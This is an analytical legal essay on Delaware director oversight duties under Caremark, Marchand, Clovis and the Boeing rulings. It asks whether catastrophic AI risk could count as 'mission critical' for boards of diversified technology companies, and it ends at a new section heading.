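# Whether catastrophic AI risk is "mission critical" at diversified technology companies

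## Director oversight duties and the mission-critical test

Under American corporate law, directors can be held liable for failing to oversee their company. When a company breaks the law or injures its customers on a large scale, shareholders may sue the directors for never seriously trying to find out what was going on, even if the directors ordered nothing improper. Most of this law comes from judges in Delaware, where many of the largest American companies incorporate, and for a long time they dismissed nearly every such case. In 2019 the state's supreme court let one proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker who had neglected food safety, a risk the court called "mission critical". Delaware judges have since expected boards to oversee such risks especially rigorously.

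It is an open question whether catastrophic AI risk is mission critical at diversified technology companies. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time) causes or enables mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, through misuse or loss of control. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all have large stakes in such models, but each also has several substantial businesses, which across the four companies include advertising, office software, social networks, retail and cloud computing. The ice cream maker in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, by contrast, made only ice cream. How much this difference matters depends on what the oversight duty requires and on what the judges meant by "mission critical."

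### Who sues, and on whose behalf

Directors owe their duties to the company, so a claim that they neglected those duties belongs to the company. But the directors control the company and would have to decide to sue themselves. Delaware law therefore lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company, so a shareholder who lost money when the share price fell recovers it only indirectly, if at all.

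Delaware's corporation statute gives the board the power to manage the company, including the power to decide whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must therefore either ask the board to bring the claim or show demand futility, meaning that the board could not decide the matter impartially. In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, applied the test as it then stood. Demand was futile if a majority of the directors faced a "substantial likelihood" of personal liability, or depended too closely on someone who did. The complaint had to set out particular facts, though the judge drew every reasonable inference from them in the shareholder's favour. In 2021, the Delaware Supreme Court merged its older tests into one in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v.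 Zuckerberg*, a case about Facebook. Judges now assess each director separately and excuse the demand if at least half of the board could not decide impartially.

In an oversight case, this preliminary question largely overlaps with the main one. To decide whether the directors can judge the claim fairly, the judge has to ask whether the alleged facts would probably make them liable. Most cases end at this stage, before the shareholder has obtained any testimony or internal correspondence through the court.

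Shareholders therefore try to collect evidence before they sue. They demand company records under section 220 of the Delaware corporation statute, then base the complaint on what the board's minutes and papers contain or omit. The Clovis shareholders obtained about 3,000 pages. In March 2025 the Delaware legislature limited this access to a defined list of mostly formal documents, such as minutes and the materials given to the board. It also required shareholders to describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and barred them from getting most emails and other informal records unless they meet a demanding standard of proof.

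### No system, or ignored warnings

The doctrine takes its name from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark was a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state laws on health-care providers, chiefly through payments connected with patient referrals. After a four-year government investigation, the company paid about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors, and the two sides settled. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement as fair, largely because he thought the claims were weak. He explained that directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt at all to have a reasonable system for getting information to the board.

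Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted that approach and gave it its present form. A shareholder can bring two kinds of oversight claim, usually called Caremark claims. A no-system claim alleges that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up board-level monitoring of a risk. A red-flag claim alleges that they had monitoring but consciously ignored clear warnings. Both require that the directors knew "that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations" (*Stone*, as reproduced in H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a chapter of an online legal casebook). Courts call this bad faith, and it is worse than gross negligence. A board that monitors badly, or mistakes a mediocre system for a good one, has not acted in bad faith.

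*Stone* shows how much latitude this standard gives directors. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions as federal law required, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The directors still won, because they had set up a reasonable reporting system and the court refused to infer from the employees' failures that the board had acted in bad faith.

Bad faith also affects whether directors can be made to pay damages. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware statute lets a company adopt a charter clause that frees directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, which is the duty to be diligent and informed. Large companies almost always have one. The clause cannot cover breaches of the duty of loyalty or acts in bad faith. The Caremark shareholders had alleged a breach of care, and if oversight had remained part of that duty, charter clauses would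 have defeated most claims for damages. *Stone* moved oversight to the duty of loyalty. H2O's editors ask students whether a charter can excuse a Caremark violation, and after *Stone* the answer must be no, because a director found liable for failed oversight has by definition acted disloyally. The move also means that shareholders must prove what the directors knew, and almost every ruling still quotes Allen's 1996 description of this as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

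### Marchand and the ice cream

Blue Bell Creameries was one of the largest ice cream manufacturers in the United States when listeria spread through its plants and into its products in early 2015. Three people died from the bacterium, which can be fatal to people with weak immune systems. The opening of the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) recounts that the company recalled all its products, shut down production at all of its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to accept new investment on terms that diluted its existing shareholders, one of whom, Jack Marchand, sued.

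The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Blue Bell had safety manuals, it commissioned audits, government inspectors visited its plants, and management reported to the board on operations. To the trial judge this meant that the company had monitoring, even if the monitoring had failed. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, in an opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine, because it was looking for something else. It wanted to know what the *board* had done about food safety, and on the facts in the complaint it found nothing. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Board Oversight* (2019) and a client note by another law firm, Troutman, both set out the allegations on which the court relied:

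- The board had no committee that dealt with food safety.
- It had no process that required management to keep it informed about food safety.
- It had no schedule for considering food safety risks at regular intervals.
- In the period before the deaths, management received reports containing red or at least yellow flags, and the minutes gave no sign that anyone had passed them on to the board.
- Management gave the board favourable information about food safety and left out reports that painted a different picture.
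- The minutes recorded no regular discussion of the subject.

Most of these are absences, and Marchand could plead them only because he had used section 220 to get the company's records. If several years of minutes never mention food safety, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019) drew attention to this use of company records to plead bad faith. A board with decent minutes can also use them to end the same kind of case early.

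The directors answered that Blue Bell had complied with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations and that management had regularly discussed operations with them. The court rejected both arguments. Managers can satisfy inspectors without the board hearing about it, and they discuss operations at every board meeting of every company. If such discussions were enough, Strine wrote in a line quoted by a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra, Caremark would be a "chimera". The board had let management decide what the directors would hear about food safety, the one subject that could ruin the company.

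The opinion does not define "mission critical". Strine wrote that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system to monitor the company's central compliance risks, and that food safety at Blue Bell was "essential and mission critical". Elsewhere he called it the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue facing the company" and a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to its business. He also mentioned more than once that Blue Bell did little besides make ice cream. It was a "monoline" (single-product) company that could thrive only if consumers liked and trusted its ice cream, and the board had neglected the question of whether "the only product it makes" was safe to eat.

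The ruling came at the pleading stage, so the court took the complaint as true and decided only that the case could continue. It did not find that any director had acted in bad faith. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stressed the unusual facts, correctly observed that the court had left later courts to decide what belongs in the new category, and urged that the category be narrow. Jones Day advises companies and their boards, so its preference for a narrow category is unsurprising.

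### Clovis and the cancer drug

The next case came within four months and involved Clovis Oncology, a young drug developer with nothing on the market. Rociletinib ("Roci"), a lung cancer treatment, was by far the most promising of its three drugs in development. The market for drugs of this type was worth an estimated $3 billion a year, and a rival drug, AstraZeneca's Tagrisso, was moving toward approval at the same time.

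The case centred on Roci's objective response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrink meaningfully under treatment. Clovis had committed itself to a standard trial protocol which, according to the complaint, allowed it to count a patient only if a second scan confirmed the shrinkage. Management also counted unconfirmed cases and told investors that the rate was around 60 percent. The board's papers showed the discrepancy. In June 2014 managers told the directors that the figure would improve as patients had their second and third scans, which made sense only if it included patients who had not yet had them. One slide marked Roci's rate "Unconfirmed" with an asterisk. Another compared Roci's 63 percent, which included unconfirmed cases, with Tagrisso's confirmed 70 percent. In December the board received a report that the rate might drop below 50 percent. Two months later the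 directors signed an annual report that repeated the inflated numbers, "with hands on their ears to muffle the alarms", in the words of Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights.

In July 2015 Clovis used the 60 percent figure to sell more than $316 million of new shares. In November, after the FDA insisted on counting only confirmed responses, the company announced the true rate, which was as low as 28 to 34 percent. Its shares immediately lost 70 percent of their value, or more than $1 billion, and six months later it withdrew its application for approval.

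Slights rejected the no-system claim because the Clovis board, unlike Blue Bell's, had a committee in charge of regulatory compliance and reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting, but he let the red-flag claim proceed. The Delaware Court of Chancery thus extended *Marchand*'s reasoning from a board that failed to monitor to one that monitored constantly but, if the complaint was right, did nothing about what it saw. Slights restated the rule that a board must exercise its oversight more rigorously where "externally imposed regulations" govern the company's mission-critical operations. Roci was Clovis's "mission critical product", so the directors should have been monitoring compliance with the trial protocol and the FDA's rules.

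He also warned the shareholders that they might still lose. If Roci "simply did not work", better oversight would not have saved it, and the shareholders would struggle to show that the directors' failure had caused the corporate trauma, the courts' term for a severe loss to the company itself.

### What the label changes

Judges expect more of a board when a risk is mission critical. Directors have wide discretion over how to monitor a company, and they may reasonably leave most risks to managers and hear about them when something goes wrong. For a mission-critical risk, after *Marchand*, they need their own system for getting information, whether or not management chooses to share it. In *Clovis*, Slights extended this reasoning to warnings. Judges had long held that a red flag counts only if a careful observer could have seen it, and he added that such an observer monitors the company's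 mission-critical regulatory matters. A director might be excused for missing a footnote on a slide about a minor product, but the footnote at Clovis concerned the product that directors had spent hours discussing at board meetings.

The "mission critical" label also helps judges decide whether directors acted in bad faith, which is probably its more important function. Bad faith is a state of mind, and directors rarely write down that they are neglecting their duties, so judges have to infer it. The more central the risk, the fewer innocent explanations there are for a board's inaction. A board with no system for monitoring a peripheral risk may just not have thought of it, which is negligence at worst, but it is much harder to believe that the directors of an ice cream company did not think of food safety. *Marchand v. Barnhill's Impact on the Duty of Oversight* (King, 2021), a student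 note in the *Boston College Law Review*, describes the inference: once a court can identify an essential compliance concern, it can conclude from the board's inaction that the directors consciously disregarded a duty they knew they had.

Directors are not liable merely because a disaster happened. The Delaware Court of Chancery said in *Clovis* that even for mission-critical matters the law "does not demand omniscience", and it repeated an older warning that holding directors liable for "wrong" business decisions would cripple a company's ability to take risks and earn returns. A board that made an honest attempt to monitor a mission-critical risk should win even if its system failed. The mission-critical label also doesn't set a high standard for the quality of the system. Strine asked for a good-faith effort, and the board in *Marchand* lost because the complaint described no effort at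 all. A regular agenda item on food safety, backed by real reports, might well have been enough to get the no-system claim dismissed.

### Four indicators

No court has defined "mission critical". Strine used the term as a description, Slights adopted it, and neither listed elements that a shareholder must prove. Four features of the two cases seem to have influenced the decisions, though this is an interpretation of the cases and not a rule that any judge has stated.

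| Indicator | Blue Bell: food safety | Clovis: the Roci trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the business | Ice cream was the only product | Nothing on sale; Roci was the most promising of three drugs in development |
| Danger to users or the public | Three deaths | Cancer patients and their doctors would rely on the misreported results; the company also understated a heart-rhythm side effect |
| Outside regulation | Federal and state food safety rules | FDA rules on clinical trials and drug approval |
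| Could failure stop the company operating? | All plants shut, then a cash crisis | No revenue, so survival depended on investors' faith in its drugs |

Share of the business is the most obvious of the four factors and the hardest to measure. Neither court gave a percentage. Sales cannot be the only measure, because Clovis had none and Roci was still its mission-critical product. Slights looked instead at what the company's prospects depended on and how its directors spent their time. By that reasoning, a product that earns little today could be mission critical if the company has staked its future on it, but it is unclear how far a court would extend this to a company with healthy profits from other sources.

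Danger to the public was prominent in *Marchand*. The JD Supra commentary read the opinion as suggesting that judges may infer a breach when regular board reports omit a critical compliance issue, "especially involving public health and safety". King likewise expected the ruling to matter most in industries "uniquely capable of causing irreparable harm". Danger to the public mattered less in *Clovis*. Slights recounted at some length the complaint's allegations that the company played down a dangerous side effect, but he based his reasoning on the response rate, and the injury he emphasized was the loss of FDA approval and the collapse of the share price. Danger to life therefore seems to strengthen a claim without being essential to it.

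Regulation is the only indicator that Slights included in his statement of the rule. Courts are more willing to find oversight liability when a board ignores legal obligations than when a lawful business risk turns out badly, and both Blue Bell and Clovis were subject to detailed legal requirements. Lawyers writing about *Clovis* at the time also emphasized regulation. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), in *In re Clovis*, described the heightened duty as one for corporations whose mission-critical operations are subject to outside regulation, and Diffley, Schiltz and Lange (2019), in *A Director's Mission*, addressed their advice especially to companies in highly regulated industries. King goes further and asks whether the company has one primary regulator. This makes some sense because an agency like the FDA tells directors in advance which compliance questions matter most, so they can hardly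 claim afterwards that they did not know.

The last indicator, whether failure could stop the company operating, overlaps with the first. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) notes that the recall pushed Blue Bell to the verge of bankruptcy. For a company with one product the two indicators coincide, because losing the product means losing the business. In a larger company, a function can meet the last indicator without meeting the first. The staff who screen a bank's transactions for money laundering, for example, bring in no revenue, but a regulator can withdraw the bank's licence over their failures.

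All four indicators were strongly present in Blue Bell, and almost as strongly in Clovis, so these two cases cannot show which indicators a shareholder could succeed without.

### Is "single-product" part of the test?

For a diversified company, most of the argument depends on the first indicator. If "mission critical" applies only to companies with a single product, or nearly so, directors of a conglomerate face only the ordinary oversight duty, however dangerous one of their products may be. But if the judges mentioned Blue Bell's single product only because it made the importance of food safety plain, a shareholder can try to prove the importance of some other risk by other means.

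The narrower view has textual support. Strine returned to the point several times. Slights wrote that the duty to monitor applies "especially" when "a monoline company operates in a highly regulated industry". In one footnote he went further, inserting the word "monoline" in square brackets into *Marchand*'s phrase about an issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation. Many practitioners read the cases this way. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019) emphasised situations in which compliance is critical to a "monoline" company. Richards Kibbe & Orbe (2019), a law firm, thought the rulings most important where the business "hinges on the success" of one product in a regulated industry. King treats single-product status and heavy regulation as the two new factors that *Marchand* introduced.

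The wider view fits the rulings better. Strine's general statement of the duty refers to a company's central compliance risks without mentioning how many products it sells, and he turns to Blue Bell only when he applies the duty. Slights's rule likewise covers any company with mission-critical operations under outside regulation. The word "especially" implies that the duty exists elsewhere too. Slights quotes the same phrase in his introduction without the word inserted in the footnote, so the emphasis in the footnote is his and not the Supreme Court's. Clovis had three drugs in development, so it was not strictly a single-product company. Slights called it monoline because one of the drugs mattered so much more than the others.

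King makes a similar allowance. Her version of the factor covers a company that makes only one product *or* has one that is "particularly significant to the company's success". This is much looser than monoline and could describe many large companies. She applies the two factors to Boeing, whose shareholders had sued after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people, and predicts that the court would let the claim proceed.

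*Mission Critical ESG and the Scope of Director Oversight Duties* (2022), by the corporate law scholar Roy Shapira, addresses the broader question of how far the stricter duty extends to environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Such matters arise at companies of every kind. If the duty stopped at single-product companies, there would be little to examine, since few large listed companies have only one product.

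Even on the wider view, single-product status still helps a shareholder show that a risk is central to the company. Marchand did not have to argue that food safety was central to an ice cream company. A shareholder of a company with six businesses has to use particular facts, before any discovery, to establish that a given risk is central to the whole enterprise, and the directors can reply that they were busy overseeing the other five businesses. Neither of the 2019 rulings shows how a judge would deal with that reply. The Court of Chancery faced a version of it in September 2021, when it ruled on Boeing.

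## How the Boeing decisions treated a company with several businesses

Boeing is best known for its airliners, but it also supplies the wider aerospace and defence industries. In 2021 it reported results separately for four business segments. Shareholders sued its directors over the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing and let the main claims proceed. After a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, she dismissed a second suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). Both cases concerned airplane safety, but the board had overhauled its safety oversight by the time of the second.

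### Four segments, one of them dominant

In her account of the facts, Zurn called Commercial Airplanes "by far the most lucrative" segment, with about 61.7 percent of Boeing's revenue in 2017 and 45 percent in 2019. The share fell because regulators grounded every 737 MAX in March 2019 after the crashes. In 2018, the last full year before the grounding, the segment produced about 60 percent of a record $101.1 billion in revenue and about 80 percent of net earnings. It also held $412 billion of the company's $490 billion order backlog. More than 4,000 of the nearly 5,900 jetliners in that backlog were 737 MAXs.

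Zurn did not return to these figures in her legal analysis. She wrote that airplane safety, like food safety in *Marchand*, was "essential and mission critical" to Boeing's business, and that it was externally regulated. She gave almost no other reason for applying the label. Footnote 249, attached to the quoted words, cites only the page of *Marchand* where Strine had used them. Footnote 250 supports the point about regulation by quoting the rule from *Clovis* on companies whose mission-critical operations are externally regulated, along with a 2020 ruling about a drug distributor.

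The body of the opinion never names the other three segments or weighs them against commercial airplanes. Zurn knew of the single-product reading. Her footnote 243 adds the same bracketed "monoline" to *Marchand*'s wording that Slights had added in *Clovis*. She applied the standard to a company with four segments without commenting on the difference.

Zurn may have said so little because nobody disputed the point. By her account, the directors argued that they had overseen safety adequately, not that safety was only one of many concerns at a large company. The latter argument would have been awkward for an aircraft manufacturer's directors to make. The ruling is therefore good authority that the stricter duty can apply to a company with several segments, but much weaker authority on how to identify a mission-critical risk when the directors contest the label, as a technology company's directors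 surely would.

Zurn came close to stating a general principle when she mentioned, as an example of a mission-critical matter, the safety of products "that are widely distributed and used by consumers". A shareholder suing over a chatbot would surely quote this. But she gave the example only in passing. Taken literally, it would make product safety mission critical at almost every consumer company, even if the product were a small part of the business, and nothing in the case required her to go that far.

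### A board with no system for safety

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and placed differently on the wings, which tended to tilt the plane's nose upward. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single external sensor of a type known to fail. If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could repeatedly force the plane into a dive, and it drove the plane down in both crashes. The manuals for American pilots did not explain the software.

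The no-system claim concerned what the board had done about safety before the first crash and between the two. Zurn went through the Supreme Court's list of missing structures in *Marchand* and found the allegations against Boeing "remarkably similar". She added that the list was not a set of requirements, since directors have great discretion over how to monitor their company. Like the court in *Marchand*, she had to take the allegations as true.

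No board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and no committee's charter mentioned it. The Audit Committee dealt with risk in general, but in practice mainly financial risk, and it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX during the plane's development. A retired director, John Briggs, had observed that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The directors answered that the Audit Committee covered risk broadly and had, for instance, responded to questions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about battery fires on another Boeing plane. Zurn replied that a few isolated occasions did not show that the board had made the committee responsible for safety. This was the closest the directors came to arguing that general oversight of a large company is enough, and Zurn rejected it. Her reasoning matters well beyond Boeing because nearly every large company has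 a committee that handles risk in general.

The board did not discuss safety regularly either. No director asked what the larger engines would mean for safety when the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, according to three people who were present. After Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, the directors held their first call about it 25 days later, and attendance was optional. At their regular two-day meeting in December, they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and another five for eight "watch items", including the disruption to 737 MAX deliveries.

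Directors heard about safety only when management chose to raise it. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the board about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened. In a half-page email, he called the fleet safe and did not mention MCAS. Later messages blamed the airline's crew and the press. Zurn described management's reports as "one-sided at best and false at worst". At the hearing, she asked the directors' lawyer where the board had told management it expected to hear about safety, and he conceded that he could not point to a written protocol.

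Serious warnings inside Boeing never reached the board. The company had found that MCAS could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it dismissed the danger by assuming that pilots would respond within four. A manager at the 737 MAX factory wrote in 2018 that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane. The internal body that handled safety complaints did not report to the board. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years. Boeing's own risk assessment was consistent with this estimate, but management kept telling the board that the plane was safe.

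The directors also argued that they had followed the FAA's long certification of the 737 MAX. Zurn rejected this argument, as the Supreme Court had rejected a similar one in *Marchand*. She thought the board had followed the certification to track production schedules and revenue.

### What the directors knew

The shareholders also had to show bad faith. Zurn was willing to infer it from the missing structures, as the Supreme Court had done in *Marchand*, but wrote that "no inference is needed" because the directors' own words proved it. Five days after the second crash, which killed 157 people, director Arthur Collins emailed lead director David Calhoun to propose that the board devote an entire meeting to quality. In a follow-up about "lessons learned", Collins recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device company where both men had been directors, began with product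 quality and safety.

Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met "very, very quickly" after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Both statements were false on the facts alleged in the complaint. Zurn took this as evidence that Calhoun, at least, had known all along what the board should have been doing.

The Collins emails are weaker evidence than the court suggested. Collins, a director, wrote them after the second crash, and in the first he said he did not believe that Boeing had a systemic quality problem. At trial, a judge might have found that he had only just realized what the board had missed, which would show hindsight rather than bad faith. But on a motion to dismiss, the shareholders were entitled to the reading that was worse for the board.

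The Boeing shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages under section 220, and the emails between directors were the most telling part. The limits that the Delaware legislature adopted in 2025 would probably prevent future shareholders from getting most such emails before they sue. Zurn's analysis suggests that gaps in the minutes and board papers can be enough without the emails, if the gaps are as large as they were at Boeing.

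### The first crash as a red flag

Zurn also allowed a red-flag claim for the period between the crashes. In most oversight cases the shareholder has to show that a warning was passed up to the board, but here the warning was the first crash, which the directors "could not help but learn about". On 12 November 2018 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the new flight-control software from airlines and pilots. The directors knew of the article but accepted Muilenburg's assurance that it was false. In February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash, they formally decided to postpone any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs or the board thought one appropriate.

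This part of the ruling may be the easiest to apply to a diversified company. Directors cannot plausibly say that they missed a public disaster involving one of the company's products, however many businesses they supervise. If a frontier model contributed to a serious incident that made the news, a court would scrutinize the board's response much more closely than anything the board had done before the incident.

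Zurn dismissed the remaining claims, including those against Boeing's officers and those over the board's decision to let Muilenburg leave with unvested stock awards worth about $38.6 million.

### The $237.5 million settlement

No court ever decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors stressed that Zurn had ruled on a partial record and said they were confident of what the full record would show. But on 5 November 2021, two months after the ruling, the parties filed a $237.5 million settlement. On its page *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms, called it the largest insurer-funded derivative settlement in the history of the Delaware Court of Chancery.

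The directors' and officers' insurers paid Boeing the $237.5 million settlement, less lawyers' fees and expenses, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*. In 2020 Boeing had estimated that the crashes and the grounding would cost it $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion in litigation costs, so the settlement covered about 1 percent of the total.

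The governance changes probably mattered more. Boeing agreed to keep at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to add one within a year. PropertyCasualty360's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021) reported that Boeing also agreed to change its bylaws to require that the chairman be an independent director. For five years, an ombudsperson would hear safety concerns from employees, including the engineers who do certification work at Boeing for the FAA. The settlement also required extensive reporting to the board on safety.

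In her 2026 opinion, Zurn lists the creation of the Aerospace Safety Committee, a board committee of independent directors, among the reforms in the settlement. By her earlier account, the board created it in August 2019. The 737 MAX was still grounded then and no shareholder had yet sued on the theory she later accepted, so the disaster prompted at least some of the reform before the litigation did.

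### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX that had left Portland, Oregon, lost a door plug at 15,000 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused door opening. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them to reach defective rivets in the fuselage, which was made by a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. They closed the plug without replacing the bolts, recording the removal or having the work inspected.

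The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX and reported 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement that had spared it prosecution over the crashes. Three public pension funds then brought a second derivative suit, against 25 current and former directors and officers.

Zurn had since joined the Delaware Supreme Court but returned to the Court of Chancery to decide the case. On 13 August 2026 she dismissed it in full and with prejudice, so the funds cannot simply file it again, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* by Nelles, Traps and colleagues. Their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented Boeing and the directors.

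This time the shareholders did not bring a no-system claim. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) attributes this to the structures Boeing had by then put in place. The board discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received regular reports on safety risks, on recent incidents and their causes, and on the system for employees to raise concerns. The Audit Committee monitored compliance with FAA rules and with the agreement with the Department of Justice.

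The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports and presentations that the board and its committees had received over three years. They alleged that nearly all of these were red flags that the directors had ignored.

### Why heavy reporting did not count as ignored warnings

Zurn held that a red flag must be a warning so clear that ignoring it would imply a conscious disregard of duty. It must also reach the directors and point to misconduct similar to what later harmed the company. She sorted the reports by subject and found that each group failed at least one of these requirements.

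Many of the reports described the ordinary difficulties of building airplanes after the pandemic: inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, and jobs done out of sequence on the assembly line. The judge classed these as business risks, which courts leave largely to directors. Other reports concerned debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, and pressure on the employees who certify planes for the FAA. The shareholders did not allege that any of these problems had contributed to the blowout, so even if the directors had neglected them, that neglect had not caused this harm.

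The issue of records for removed parts was harder, because a missing record was part of what went wrong with the door plug. Annual compliance reports stated that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and formal notices. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what those notices were about, so Zurn refused to treat them as warnings about removal records. This demanding standard has the awkward consequence that a vague report protects directors better than a precise one. A diligent director would presumably have asked what the FAA was investigating, though failing to ask is closer to negligence than to bad faith.

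The shareholders had more evidence on "stamping", where workers certify that a manufacturing step has been completed properly. The board's committees heard for years that some of these certifications were wrong. According to the 2023 compliance report, the problem had remained steady since 2021, and efforts to fix it had yet to produce "meaningful improvement". Zurn emphasized that management had studied the causes, retrained employees, simplified instructions and kept the committees informed. In her view, managers were working on a continuing risk, and the reports did not give the board notice that it had to step in.

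She also objected to the theory as a whole, because treating every candid report as a red flag would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She accepted the directors' argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She was right, because if each report added to the directors' legal risk, a prudent board would ask for fewer reports, and the doctrine would discourage the oversight it exists to promote.

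The shareholders also argued that the board had knowingly set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely and legally. They relied on a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a mining company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted safety laws to save money. Zurn saw little resemblance, because nobody claimed that the targets themselves were illegal and, according to the complaint, Boeing had delayed planned increases when defects or regulators' orders required it.

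Some practitioners think she was stricter with the shareholders than other recent judges have been. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast the decision with a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank. In that ruling, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, held that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did so alone. Yim and colleagues acknowledge that the facts were different. In McCormick's view, the Regions board deliberately delayed ending illegal practices until it had a plan to replace the revenue, and the Boeing shareholders did not allege a comparable choice. Still, the 95 pages of reports would have looked more serious to a judge who considered them together.

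### The two boards compared

| | First suit: the 737 MAX crashes | Second suit: the door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for safety | None until April 2019 | Aerospace Safety Committee, with the Audit Committee covering compliance |
| Discussion by the board | No regular discussion | At every board meeting, plus at least 23 meetings of the safety committee |
| Reports from management | At management's discretion, and mostly favourable | Regular, and candid about problems |
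| Employees' safety concerns | No route to the board | Regular updates to the board and its committees |
| First response to the accident | Optional call after 25 days | Safety committee met within a day |
| Harm to people | 346 deaths | Eight minor injuries |
| Result | No-system and red-flag claims proceeded, then settled | Red-flag claim dismissed |

The comparison is imperfect. The door plug failed because of a manufacturing error, while the earlier planes crashed because of their design, a difference Debevoise also notes. Nobody died in the door plug case, but Zurn based the dismissal on what the directors had been told and how the company had responded, not on the small number of injuries.

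The "mission critical" label made little difference in the second Boeing case. The shareholders again called airplane safety mission critical, and Zurn did not question it. She used the phrase only when describing their claim and repeating the caution from *Clovis* about omniscience. Proving that a risk is mission critical helps a shareholder most when the board has no system for it, and only slightly once the board has a working one.

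### How far Boeing helps a shareholder of a technology company

After Boeing, the directors of Alphabet or Microsoft cannot defeat an oversight claim merely by pointing out that their company has several segments. The decisions also suggest that directors would be protected if they gave a committee explicit responsibility for catastrophic AI risk, received regular reports that included bad news, and could show that someone acted on them. The requirement that a warning resemble the later harm would help them too. Repeated reports to the board that a model leaked private data, for example, would probably not count as a red flag for an attack in which someone used the model to make a biological weapon.

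The analogy is weaker on centrality. Boeing was less diversified than its four segments suggest, because aerospace safety matters in its other work too. When Collins proposed the special board meeting, he wanted it to cover the Air Force's grounding of Boeing's tanker aircraft and the crash of a 767 cargo plane, as well as the two 737 MAX crashes. The Aerospace Safety Committee oversees all of Boeing's aerospace products and services. Boeing sold to different customers, but a reputation for unsafe aircraft would hurt it with most of them.

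A shareholder of a technology company could try a similar argument, since one frontier model may run inside a search engine, an office suite and a cloud service. That would show that the technology is important to several businesses, but not that the catastrophic risk is. The risk comes mainly from what the model can do and how well the company controls access to it, and a single laboratory may be responsible for much of that. An advertising business can depend heavily on AI without adding much to the risk of mass casualties.

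A court would also find it harder to infer bad faith by a technology company's directors. Everyone on Boeing's board knew that airplanes can crash, and the FAA had to certify each new model. Directors of a technology company could more credibly say that they considered an AI catastrophe speculative, at least if their company's documents did not treat it as a serious possibility.

The biggest difference is the dangerous product's share of the company's business. Commercial airplanes produced about four-fifths of Boeing's earnings in the year of the first crash, and the 737 MAX was the fastest-selling plane in its history. Zurn set no minimum share of revenue, and she cited a figure of 45 percent for 2019, so a share below half did not concern her. But she never had to consider a dangerous product that was a minor part of a company, or one whose failure the rest of the company could easily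 survive.

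## Oversight claims about a small or secondary part of a large company

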